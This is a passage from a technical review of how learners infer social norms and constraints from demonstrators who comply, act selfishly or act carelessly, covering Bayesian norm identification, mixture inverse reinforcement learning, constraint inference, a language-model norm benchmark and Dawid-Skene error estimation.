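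Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. If walkers expect to be scolded for breaking a norm, even selfish ones might keep off the grass when there is a norm and cross it when there isn't, so their behaviour would become informative. The likelihood above leaves this out because it treats the choice of route and the reaction to it as separate.

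### How well the 2016 system worked

Cranefield and colleagues tested their system on a random network of 35 places. Seven of the 1,932 norms that the learner considered were in force. It watched up to 20 journeys, with sanctions visible, and then adopted the 18 or so most probable norms, even those that were less probable than having no norm. The researchers repeated each test 50 times.

They scored the learner by its behaviour, since differently worded norms can have the same effect. Precision is the share of the journeys it would make under its learned norms that respect the real ones. Recall is the share of permitted journeys that it would still allow itself. The averages were:

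| Journeys that ignored the norms | Precision after 1 journey | Precision after 20 | Recall after 1 journey | Recall after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.6% | 64.8% | 43.2% | 95.5% |
| 30% | 40.4% | 67.4% | 31.5% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.5% | 62.3% | 34.8% | 81.0% |
| 100% | 35.1% | 56.8% | 23.0% | 74.2% |

Cranefield and colleagues call the first column the probability of violation, but a traveller who ignores the norms may still respect them by accident.

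The system was robust to disobedience. Raising the disobedience rate from 1% to 60% hardly changed its precision and lowered its recall by about 14 points. In the last row, nobody was trying to comply. A norm that has no effect on behaviour can't be inferred from it, so the information must have come from the sanctions.

However, precision stayed near 60%, so an agent that relied on this system would have broken a real norm on more than a third of its journeys. When nearly everyone complied, recall more than doubled between one journey and twenty, but precision was about the same. The learner mostly got better at dropping restrictions that didn't exist rather than at finding real ones.

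The older methods did far worse. With 30% of journeys ignoring the norms, the punishment-based method ended at 5% precision and 0.9% recall, and the obedience-based method scored zero on both. Both methods classified nearly every permitted journey as forbidden. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the real norms in their own system's language, which made the comparison somewhat uneven. But the obedience-based method also scored zero when only 1% of journeys ignored the norms, so norm-breaking can't have been its only problem.

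### Searching without a list

A list of candidate norms works for a network of 35 places, but not for norms with nested conditions. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaced the list with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds norms piece by piece and gives each a prior probability. The grammar gave "no norm" a prior of one half and favoured short, general norms over long, specific ones.

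They tested it on a simulated robot arm that cleared coloured blocks from a table into three zones. The real norm was that after a red block went into zone 1, the next block had to go into zone 2, except that a square block could also go into zone 3. A compliant robot chose at random among the permitted zones, so a compliant move is three times as probable under a norm that permits one zone as it is without the norm, and 1.5 times as probable under a norm that permits two. A move that fits a norm is therefore stronger evidence for it if the norm is strict, which partly offsets the advantage the prior gives to simple norms.

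The learner searched the possible norms with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of sampling methods that includes Gibbs sampling. It started from a random norm. At each step it picked one part of the current norm, regenerated that part from the grammar, and either kept the new version or reverted to the old one. It was more likely to keep norms that explained the observations well or had a high prior probability.

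When up to about a quarter of the robot's performances ignored the norm, the real norm or an equivalent one had the highest posterior probability. At higher shares, "no norm" was sometimes more probable. With enough observations, the real norm should eventually become the most probable even at these higher shares, as long as some performances are compliant and the learner knows what share ignore the norm, as it did here.

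The norms that the search visited most often gave a precision of between 77% and 98%, even when more than half of the performances ignored the norm. The 2016 precision was 60%, but on a harder task. On the old network, the new method scored 68% precision and 90% recall when 1% of journeys ignored the norms. When 30% did, it scored slightly worse than the old method on both measures. The new method's advantage is a much richer language for expressing norms.

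The searches also failed to converge. Cranefield and Dhiman ran ten from different starting points and compared the variation between them with the variation within each. This statistic should fall towards 1 as the searches get longer, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The method was good at finding a plausible norm, but its output was therefore not a reliable guide to how uncertain the learner should be.

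### How people separate norms from desires

These systems do not model in any detail why a traveller ignores the norm, whereas people think about what others want. Tan and Ong tested three accounts of how people do this, using their stories about a diner's tray and a pedestrian's litter. Each story has an actor, who can comply or not, and an onlooker, who can object or stay silent. Both have private desires, and they share the norm if there is one.

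In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly. In the joint-effect model, norms and desires both affect actions, but norms don't change desires. In the desire-mediation model, a norm affects actions only by changing what people want.

All three are close relatives of a mixture model, with the desire as each person's hidden type. The probability that the actor returns the tray is

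P(return | norm) = Σ P(desire | norm) × P(return | desire, norm),

where the sum runs over wanting and not wanting to return it. The onlooker's desire plays the same part as private punishment does for Cranefield and colleagues. Someone who asks for a tray to be put away may be enforcing a norm, or may just dislike the mess.

Tan and Ong asked some participants for the ingredients of these sums, such as how likely someone is to return a tray that they don't want to return when a norm requires it. They then compared each model's conclusions with the judgements of about fifty other participants per story, who considered what the actor and onlooker might do and rated how likely the norm and the desires were. They also tried models with only desires or only norms. The correlations with people's judgements were:

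| Model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The fully connected model had the best average over the two stories, at 0.939, compared with 0.931 for joint effect and 0.905 for desire mediation. Those margins are small, and in the tray story the fully connected model came last of the three and only tied with the desires-only model. Two of the participants' judgements are better evidence for it. Participants thought that a norm changes what people want, which contradicts the joint-effect model. They also thought that a norm makes compliance more likely even when the desire stays the same, which contradicts desire mediation.

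The bottom row matters most for norm learning. People allow for the possibility that somebody just didn't feel like complying, so a model that explains behaviour by norms alone, as the model without types did on the lawn, is a poor match for how people reason.

The experiment doesn't show how people learn an unfamiliar norm from a crowd, because it had one actor and one onlooker, and many participants were already sure that the norm existed. Participants' ratings also varied a good deal, so the averages may combine several different ways of reasoning.

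### When the learner assumes that everyone complies

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put a similar idea to work in a simulated village, where agents pick apples, clean a river and respect each other's territory. The learner updates its belief in each norm after every step:

P(norm | actions) ∝ P(norm) × P(actions | norm), where P(action | norm) ∝ exp(Q)

Q is the reward an agent can expect from the action and everything that follows it, minus the penalty for breaking the norm. The learner computes Q by planning from the other agent's point of view, so it knows which actions are convenient for that agent. This is a big improvement on the indifferent traveller. When an agent leaves a ripe apple alone, that is strong evidence for a norm, because without one the agent would probably have eaten the apple.

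In the main experiment, the learner watched three experienced agents that were certain of five norms. It considered 68 candidate norms and counted a norm as learned once its probability reached 0.95. After 300 steps, its recall, the share of real norms it had learned, was 0.83. Earlier methods that learned habits by trial and error, without a model of other agents, needed millions of steps.

Precision was only 0.32, though, down from 0.47 a quarter of the way through, as the learner kept adding norms. These averages imply that it had inferred about thirteen norms, four real and nine false. With a single real norm in force, precision was 0.06, which also implies about nine false norms. Most of the false norms therefore can't have been distorted versions of real ones.

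Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan traced many of the false norms to accidental regularities, like the supposed ban on moving about when the river was very dirty. The learner also missed real norms because agents found them hard to obey, as happened with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. It often adopted overlapping norms too. If the real rule applies when the river is more than 30% dirty, a rule for 40% fits much of the same evidence. Comparing whole sets of norms could show that the first rule makes the second unnecessary, but this learner updated each norm separately, so it adopted both.

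The learner assumes that everyone tries to comply, so it has no selfish type. It can treat a violation only as an unlikely slip, and it counts the tenth violation by the same agent as heavily as the first. One agent who keeps stealing apples could therefore make the learner reject a property norm that everyone else respects, just as the sixth walker did with the lawn norm. The main experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because every experienced agent was committed to the norms. Its recall of 0.83 was therefore measured without free riders.

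In a second experiment, six agents lived for a limited time, and newcomers who had to learn the norms replaced those that died. Prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive even with lifespans of 600 steps, although a single learner had picked up most of them within 300. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this collective forgetting. They suggest it happened because agents had few chances to see others fulfil an obligation, and because agents drew a new set of norms to follow every ten steps and so often gave up on an obligation halfway through.

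Agents that drop a duty because their attention has moved elsewhere behave much like careless demonstrators. A learner whose model included a careless type could attribute some unfinished duties to carelessness and keep its belief in the norm. Without that type, each lapse weakens the learner's belief, so it complies less often and gives the next newcomer even less evidence of the norm. Errors that would be tolerable in one observer can therefore cause a whole community to lose the norm.

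### Language-model agents among rule-breakers

More recent work tests whether language models can infer norms without an explicit probability model. In the NormGym benchmark, Li and colleagues use 50 hidden norms, which they made arbitrary so that models can't just remember them. One norm allows agents to leave only by the left door, and another allows them to move only on even-numbered turns. Others require a zigzag queue or assign a different exit to each shirt colour.

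A newcomer spends 200 steps in a community of six to ten agents. One of the other agents takes the shortest route to its goal whether or not the norm forbids it, so it is selfish in the sense used here. A red cross appears over any agent that breaks the norm. The newcomer must then complete new tasks in which the shortest route always violates the norm. A trial counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes the task without breaking the norm.

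The test covered seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third with 24.0%, behind Claude Opus 5 (55.3%) and GPT-5.6 Sol. Four smaller open models, from the GLM, Qwen, Llama and Ministral families, all scored below 4%. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly as well in surroundings it hadn't seen before (51.3%), so what it had learned wasn't tied to one room. It scored lowest, at 30.3%, on norms for sharing out seats, doors and space, which often require keeping track of which agent belongs to which group or who has already taken what.

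People reached 88%, but that figure is based on the best performance on each of 25 norms, because Li and colleagues only wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. It doesn't measure how well an average person would do.

The community should be easy to learn from. Red crosses show the newcomer who the violator is. Sanctions are also certain and immediate, so one unpunished move rules out every norm that would forbid it. Cranefield and colleagues' learner would have divided the odds of such a norm by 50 after each unpunished move. Yet in the run described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol made no use of these moves and gave up its mistaken belief only after it was penalized itself.

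The models learned from other agents' violations, but less than from their own. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalized. Most human participants reported relying on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

Like the village learners, the models also tended to infer too many norms. Li and colleagues split each model's final belief into separate rules and found that 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules had no basis in the real norm. In one case it described the correct queue almost perfectly but also invented an exit route and several no-go areas.

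Whether models mistake habits for norms seems to depend on the model and the setting. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had handled perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found much more copying. Its newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, joined a group of agents that discussed exam questions and refused to share their answers unless it followed a hidden style rule. The only sanction was the reply "No response", which gave no hint of what was wrong.

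In one test, the rule required messages to include a certain symbol, but the other agents also used a second symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Newcomers copied all of these extras, even when the researchers penalized it, and those that followed the real rule best copied the most. Add-on modules that took into account which messages had led to a refusal reduced the copying but did not stop it.

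The two results are compatible. In NormGym, a red cross marks the move that broke the norm, whereas a refusal to answer could be due to any feature of the message. Because all the established members of the discussion group both obeyed the rule and shared the habits, watching them couldn't reveal which of the two was required. A member who obeyed the rule without the habits, and still got answers, would have shown that the habits were unnecessary.

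Training has not yet fixed the problem. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and tested it on others of the same kind. The most successful version learned both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were permitted. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching others.

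## How are rewards and constraints learned from several kinds of demonstrator?

On the lawn, a single crossing rate describes everything a walker might do. A driver crossing a city has thousands of possible routes, too many to estimate a separate probability for each. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates a reward function that represents what the driver wants, then derives the probability of every route from it. Related methods estimate constraints, which can represent norms by marking states or actions as off limits whatever reward they would bring.

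Researchers have extended both reward learning and constraint learning to mixed groups of demonstrators. The resulting methods work fairly well when demonstrators want different things, but much less well when some of them break the rules.

### One reward per type

The most common starting point is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It describes a route ξ by its features φ(ξ), such as its length or the number of hills, and gives each feature a weight w. The probability of the route is

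P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) ÷ Z(w)

The product w · φ(ξ) is the route's total reward, the sum of each feature times its weight. Dividing by Z(w), the sum of exp(w · φ) over every possible route, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with a higher reward are more probable, but worse ones remain possible, so the model allows for mistakes. The distribution is called "maximum entropy" because it is the most random one that matches the demonstrators' average features, and so it involves the fewest other assumptions about them.

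In the lawn example, the only feature is whether the walker saves a minute. A weight of log 9 (about 2.2) on this feature gives a crossing probability of 0.9.

The mixture form gives each type its own weights:

P(ξ) = Σₖ πₖ exp(wₖ · φ(ξ)) ÷ Z(wₖ)

EM fits it in the usual way. Given the responsibilities rᵢₖ, the M-step moves each type's weights in the direction

Σᵢ rᵢₖ [φ(ξᵢ) − average φ expected under wₖ]

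After the first E-step on the lawn, for example, the selfish type accounts for 6.09 crossings in 6.3 walks. A weight of 2.2 predicts only 5.67 crossings, so the weight goes up.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) developed an early version of this approach in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. Their example is a driver who drives safely to the store one day and rushes to a meeting the next. They call the types intentions and give each one its own reward function. Most earlier work with several demonstrators assumed that everyone wanted the same thing and differed only in reliability.

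Their likelihood differs slightly from the one above. The demonstrator chooses one action at a time, and an action is more probable if it leads to more reward later. They compared this likelihood with six other methods on a single simulated demonstrator, whose routes they cut off after 60 steps. With 30 or more routes, their likelihood produced the most rewarding behaviour. Maximum entropy did less well, and they suggest that it is better suited to very long routes.

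Once the learner has learned the types, it can use them to serve a new person. It observes one route, uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each type, averages the types' reward functions using those probabilities, and plans for the average. This is a sensible way to guess what somebody wants, but it would be a poor way to follow a norm. In the lawn example, a compliant walker who crosses one time in ten has a weight of −2.2 on crossing, and a selfish walker has a weight of 2.2. If both types are equally probable, the average is zero, so crossing the grass doesn't affect the learner's reward. A norm learner should copy the compliant type instead of the average.

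These mixtures are as sensitive to their starting point as the simpler ones described earlier. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, propose clustering the routes by their features and starting EM from those clusters.

### How many types are there?

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had to fix the number of types in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed that requirement with a Dirichlet process mixture, a prior that sets no limit on the number of types. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same prior in a form known as the Chinese restaurant process. Each new customer in an imaginary restaurant tends to join a busy table but sometimes starts a new one. With M routes in total, the prior probabilities for the type of the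 latest one are:

- existing type k: Mₖ ÷ (M − 1 + α)
- a new type: α ÷ (M − 1 + α)

Mₖ is the number of other routes already assigned to type k, and α controls how readily new types appear.

Suppose the first five walkers on the lawn fall into two groups, three who mostly keep off and two who mostly cross, and α is 1. The sixth walker then has prior probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of belonging to the first group, the second group and a new type. If the two groups cross at rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and every crossing rate is equally likely for a new type, these probabilities become 0.2%, 85% and 15% after the sixth walker crosses three times.

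Bighashdel and colleagues draw one type at random from these probabilities, create a new type if the draw calls for one, delete any type that has lost all its routes, and then adjust the rewards. All the types share a neural network that turns raw features into more useful ones, and each type has its own weights on those features. In simulated worlds with between one and six true reward functions, versions of the method fixed at two or five types did worse when that number was wrong. Versions that adapted the number of types were less sensitive to the true number, but their performance depended on α. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, while higher values produced more types and worse imitation.

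Zhu and colleagues prefer to set the number of types by hand. They argue that when types can change over time, Dirichlet process models often create redundant types and switch rapidly among them. Their own switching model, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, found types in mice that are easy to interpret. Thirsty mice in a labyrinth had one type that went straight to the water and another that went back to the entrance and stayed there. Mice with free access to water had an exploring type instead of the water-seeking one.

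In another experiment, mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the researchers switched the sides once a mouse had learned the right one. Models with two and three types both fitted reasonably well, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because the result made more biological sense. Under the first type, mice returned to a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. Under the second, which the researchers call "disengaged", mice also stayed after a success but chose more or less at random after a failure, and were correct 64% of the time. Under the third, they switched sides regardless of the outcome and were correct 56% of the time.

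The disengaged type resembles a careless demonstrator, but the model gives it a separate reward function and so treats inattentive mice as having different goals from attentive ones.

A mixture of rewards has the same problem with norms. It would describe the five walkers as three people who like the paved path and two who like the short cut. That description fits their behaviour, but a newcomer couldn't learn from it whether crossing the lawn is allowed.

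### Ruling out a state

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the other end. They assume that the learner already knows the reward, and look for the constraints that best explain why people don't simply take the most rewarding routes. For a set of constraints C, the likelihood of the observed routes D is

P(D | C) = ∏ᵢ exp(R(ξᵢ)) 1_C(ξᵢ) ÷ Z(C)

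R(ξᵢ) is the reward of route i. The indicator 1_C(ξᵢ) is 1 if the route satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise. Z(C) sums only over the routes that satisfy every constraint.

Forbidding a state removes every route through it from Z(C). If nobody took any of those routes, the observed routes become more probable, because the total probability is divided among fewer routes. The best single constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from routes that people could have taken but didn't.

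A walker who cares only about time crosses the lawn with probability 0.9 and takes the paved path with probability 0.1. If the grass is forbidden, only the path remains, so its probability rises to 1. If two walkers take six walks in total and never cross the lawn, the evidence favors the constraint over no constraint by a factor of a million.

The method can't find a rule that nobody is tempted to break. Scobee and Sastry tested it on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, with 100 routes from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It found several constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone would have made that move even without the ban.

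Maximizing likelihood can also produce too many rules. Forbidding a state that nobody visited never lowers the likelihood, so the best-fitting set of constraints forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry guard against this by adding constraints one at a time, taking the one that removes the most probability, and stopping when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. This greedy search is also much faster than trying every set of constraints, since a 9-by-9 grid has 2⁸¹ possible sets for its squares alone. They prove that the set it finds removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

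They then tried it on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle, but also placed three constraints where there was nothing to avoid. They estimated the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space before the obstacle was there. This is a good way to separate what people want from what stops them, but such recordings are seldom available for norms. The newcomer to the lawn, for example, has no record of how people walked before the norm existed.

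### Different rules or different tastes?

When there are several types of demonstrator, the learner has to determine what the types share. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods in which each type has its own constraints from methods in which all types share the same constraints and differ only in their rewards.

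Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, take the first approach. Their example is that trucks and cars should keep different distances from the vehicle in front, so a single constraint would be wrong for one of them. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A neural network estimates how often each type takes each action in each state. The learner assigns every route outright to the type under which it is most probable.
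2. For each type, a second network estimates how permissible each action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing that type's routes with those of an imitator.
3. The imitator learns to earn as much reward as it can while respecting each type's constraints and keeping the types' behaviour distinct.

The process stops when the imitator reproduces the demonstrations. Judging whole routes instead of single actions is sensible, because different types of demonstrator can behave identically for much of a route.

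On the lawn, this design could correctly separate the walkers who keep off the grass from those who don't. But it would describe them as following two different rules, with crossing forbidden to the first group and allowed to the second. Separate rules are right for trucks and cars, but the lawn is supposed to have one norm that some people ignore, and the method cannot represent that. Because every type has the same reward, the method has to attribute any difference in behaviour to constraints, so it would give the same answer if there were no norm and the first group simply enjoyed the longer walk.

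Shah and colleagues take the second approach in Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), the 2026 method whose EM steps came up earlier. The probability of a route is

P(ξ) = Σₖ πₖ exp(wₖ · φ(ξ)) 1_C(ξ) ÷ Z(C, wₖ)

Each type k has its own reward weights wₖ, but the set of forbidden squares C is the same for everyone. The algorithm starts with no constraints, equal mixing weights and random reward weights. It then alternates between a pass of EM, using the gradient given above, and a greedy search for constraints until the likelihood converges. Like Scobee and Sastry's, the search stops when the gain falls below a threshold. It considers only squares that nobody visited, and it uses all the types at once. A square counts as suspicious if it would have attracted some of the demonstrators but none of them went there.

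MOCI makes the opposite mistake to the method of Qiao and colleagues, because it treats every difference between demonstrators as a difference in preference. On a lawn with a norm, it would infer that three people prefer the paved path, two prefer the short cut, and no norm exists.

### How well the shared-constraint method works

Shah and colleagues illustrate MOCI on a 6-by-6 grid with grass, rocks, water and plain ground. Simulated travellers go from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. One type likes grass and the other likes rocks, and neither can enter the water. The learner receives ten routes from each type, shuffled together and unlabelled.

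It correctly marked the water as forbidden and inferred that one type liked grass and disliked rocks, while the other had the opposite preferences. But it also wrongly marked several unvisited squares of ordinary ground as forbidden. A direct route crosses only 11 of the 36 squares, so twenty travellers with similar aims can easily leave some harmless squares unvisited.

False constraints became rarer with more routes and with a higher threshold. They became slightly more common when the grid grew but the number of routes stayed at 20. But setting the threshold too high misses real constraints, and Shah and colleagues call choosing it arguably the most critical step.

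On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI recovered the constraints more accurately than two earlier methods. Its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a successor to Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for a neural-network method. If each square is either right or wrong, those errors correspond to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong squares out of 25. MOCI took 0.69 seconds, the successor method took 0.29 and the neural-network method took 8.9.

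It is tempting to credit the types for this, since both rivals assume that all demonstrators are alike. But Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with only one type, on data that really came from two, and it did almost as well. The averages over 50 runs were:

| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the constraints | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of inferred constraints that were real | 85.7% | 86.9% |
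| Share of real constraints found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Share of permitted squares wrongly forbidden | 2.2% | 2.1% |

With one type, MOCI's error is about the same as the 0.027 with which it beat the rivals, so the types probably explain little of its lead. A likelier reason is that MOCI estimates the reward from the routes, while the rivals take the reward as given.

Adding the second type improved the fit by only 0.033 in log-likelihood per route, though Shah and colleagues report that the improvement was statistically significant. Over twenty routes, that makes the data about twice as probable, which is a small gain for an extra set of reward weights.

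The weak effect makes sense given how the search works. The search never marks a square as forbidden if any demonstrator entered it, whatever the demonstrators' types. The types matter only for estimating how attractive the unvisited squares would have been, and here both types were heading for the same corner.

The test is also easy for a norm learner. The water was physically impassable, so it was more like a wall than a norm. And both types of demonstrator disliked water, so they had a reason to avoid it even without the constraint.

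### One violation is enough

Shah and colleagues introduce their method with the example of aggressive and cautious drivers who are all subject to the same speed limits. MOCI could not learn a speed limit from these drivers if even one of them broke it.

The reason is the indicator 1_C(ξ). It is the same for every type, so it comes outside the sum:

P(ξ) = 1_C(ξ) × Σₖ πₖ exp(wₖ · φ(ξ)) ÷ Z(C, wₖ)

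If a route breaks a constraint, its probability is zero under every type, whatever the mixing weights or rewards. The likelihood of the whole dataset is a product over routes, so it is also zero. In the lawn example, the first two walkers favoured the constraint by a million to one, but the third walker's single crossing reduces its likelihood to zero, however many careful walkers follow. The model can therefore never learn that a state is forbidden if any selfish demonstrator enters it.

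Restricting the search to unvisited squares hides the problem, because the zeros never appear in the calculation. The algorithm just never considers the norm.

More data make this worse. Suppose there is a norm against crossing the grass, and only one walk in a hundred breaks it. The chance of seeing no crossings is 37% after 100 walks and 0.7% after 500. Someone who watches longer is less likely to learn the norm, even though the evidence for it grows stronger. For the British 20 mph limits described earlier, a handful of cars would be enough to rule out the norm.

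The problem has been known for years. Scobee and Sastry wrote that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and hoped that later work would relax this requirement. Shah and colleagues likewise list occasional speed-limit violations among the cases MOCI doesn't handle.

### A cost that only some people pay

The repair is to let types differ in how they respond to the norm, as well as in what they want. For a candidate norm n, the probability of a route under type k becomes

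P(ξ | n, k) = exp(βₖ [Rₖ(ξ) − λₖ vₙ(ξ)]) ÷ Zₖ(n)

- vₙ(ξ) is the number of times the route breaks the norm.
- λₖ is the cost that type k attaches to each violation.
- βₖ is how closely the type's behaviour follows its own interests. At zero, it chooses at random.

The mixture likelihood then averages over the types as before. If saving a minute is worth 2.2 to everyone, this one formula produces all three types on the lawn:

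| Type | β | λ | Crossing probability with the norm | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Careless | 0 | any | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A hard constraint is the case where λ is infinite. Making λ infinite only for the compliant type avoids the zero-likelihood problem that arises when it is infinite for everyone. If compliant and selfish walkers are equally common, the evidence from the five original walkers would then favour the norm by about 31,000 to 1, compared with 167,000 to 1 under the finite λ. The difference comes from the walker who crossed once. An infinite λ means that this walker has to be selfish, although selfish people rarely keep to the paved path on two walks out of three. A finite λ allows for a compliant person who slipped.

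EM can estimate the costs too. In the M-step, the gradient for λₖ is

βₖ Σᵢ rᵢₖ [expected violations − vₙ(ξᵢ)]

so a type's cost goes up as long as it breaks the norm less often than the model predicts. The search for norms has to change as well. It must score every state, including those that people entered, by the full likelihood.

A finite penalty makes norms harder to distinguish from tastes. A compliant walker who attaches a penalty to crossing the grass behaves exactly like one who dislikes walking on it. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that even with ordinary constraints, infinitely many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same routes.

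Several published methods include part of this fix. The most similar in concept is Cranefield and colleagues' 2016 norm-identification system, which applies a hard norm only to the journeys that comply. But it uses a fixed compliance rate and doesn't learn what travellers want.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) is the closest in form. It multiplies a shared cost by a weight, which corresponds to λ, and subtracts the result from each task's reward. But the weight varies between tasks, not between people. The learner is also given each task's reward and the demonstrations that belong to it, so there are no hidden types to infer.

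*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) replaces the hard constraint with a soft one, which limits the average cost over many routes. This allows single violations, so they no longer get zero probability. But an average, like a single noise level, can't distinguish a few habitual violators from many occasional ones.

Another option is to have somebody rank the demonstrations. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe a method by Papadimitriou and Brown that gives violations a finite weight, chosen so that preferred routes score higher than less preferred ones. Violators are then useful as examples of what not to do. But whoever ranks the routes must already have some idea of the norm, which the newcomer to the lawn lacks.

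Other methods relax different assumptions but still need every demonstrator to follow the constraints. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) infers shared constraints from people whose rewards differ and are unknown. Its method treats any blend of the demonstrated behaviours as safe, so a single selfish demonstrator would enlarge the safe set for everyone. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) lets the learner trade some safety for reward and take potentially unsafe steps, but it still learns from safe demonstrations.

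None of these methods combines a shared norm, unlabelled types that respond to it differently, and rewards learned from the same routes. Qiao and colleagues' method would be the easiest to adapt for selfish demonstrators, by giving one type the norm and the other no constraints. Careless demonstrators also need a separate β. Scobee and Sastry include β in their model but absorb it into the reward that all demonstrators share, so every demonstrator is equally careful.

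## Can careless demonstrators be recognised without labels?

To allow for careless demonstrators, a learner has to identify them, usually without labels showing which of their actions were mistakes. Medicine had a similar problem long before robotics, because several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently, with no way to check the true answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate and the true answers together, using only the pattern of agreement among the observers' answers.

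### Learning from agreement

For one question, the model gives the observers' answers the probability

P(a₁, a₂, …) = Σⱼ pⱼ ∏ₘ hₘ(aₘ | j)

- j runs over the possible true answers, and pⱼ is how common each one is.
- aₘ is the answer that observer m gives.
- hₘ(aₘ | j) is the probability that observer m gives that answer when the truth is j.

This is a mixture model, but the hidden category belongs to the question instead of the person. A person's reliability is a parameter to estimate, like a crossing rate on the lawn. EM alternates between estimating the true answers and updating the error rates. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure" for this purpose.

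Agreement rates are enough to identify a careless demonstrator, as a small example shows. Suppose that A, B and C answer many yes-or-no questions, and that each is equally accurate whichever answer is true. Two of them with accuracies p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If A and B agree on 82% of questions, and each agrees with C on 58%, then A and B must be right 90% of the time and C 60%. So C can be recognised as the careless one without checking any answers.

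Two observers would not be enough. An agreement rate of 82% could come from two people who are each right 90% of the time, or from one who is always right and one who is right 82% of the time. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* recommends at least three independent observers for this reason, and gives the example of three radiologists assessing the same patients.

Even with three demonstrators, agreement rates that fit accuracies of 90%, 90% and 60% also fit 10%, 10% and 40%, which would mean everybody is mostly wrong. The learner has to either assume that people are usually right or check a few answers.

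The product in the formula assumes that observers make their errors independently, given the true answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption of the model. The assumption is plausible for careless people, who have no reason to make the same mistake on the same question.

### From answers to actions

An action can be treated as an answer to the question of what to do in a situation. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to imitation learning, in which a learner copies demonstrated behaviour, in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. Actions are harder to compare than answers because demonstrators may never face the same situation, each action affects which situation comes next, and there may be several good options.

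Their method, ILEED, assumes one best policy, π*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy of demonstrator i is

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) ÷ |A|

Here |A| is the number of available actions and ρᵢ(s) is the demonstrator's skill in state s, between 0 and 1. At a skill of 1 the demonstrator follows the best policy, and at 0 they choose uniformly at random, like the careless type on the lawn. Skill varies between states because the model combines scores for the abilities each state calls for with scores for how much of each ability the demonstrator has. The learner fits the policy and all these scores together to maximise the probability of the demonstrations.

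On the lawn, a compliant walker who crosses one time in ten has a skill of 0.8 if the best policy is never to cross. The walker follows that policy on 80% of walks and chooses at random on the rest, crossing on half of those. But the same behaviour also fits a skill of 1 and a best policy of crossing one time in ten. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can resolve such ambiguities if the learner already knows which abilities each state requires, and if a demonstrator's skill in some states sufficiently constrains their skill in others.

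ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and up to 60%. In a simulated grid with obstacles, one demonstrator followed a good policy 99% of the time and the other nine acted at random 99% of the time. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.18 for plain copying.

In another test, each of three demonstrators was an expert at one task and nearly random at the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 and ILEED scored 0.70, because it could learn each task from the demonstrator who was good at it. When all three demonstrators were good at all three tasks, ILEED scored 0.89, below their 0.94.

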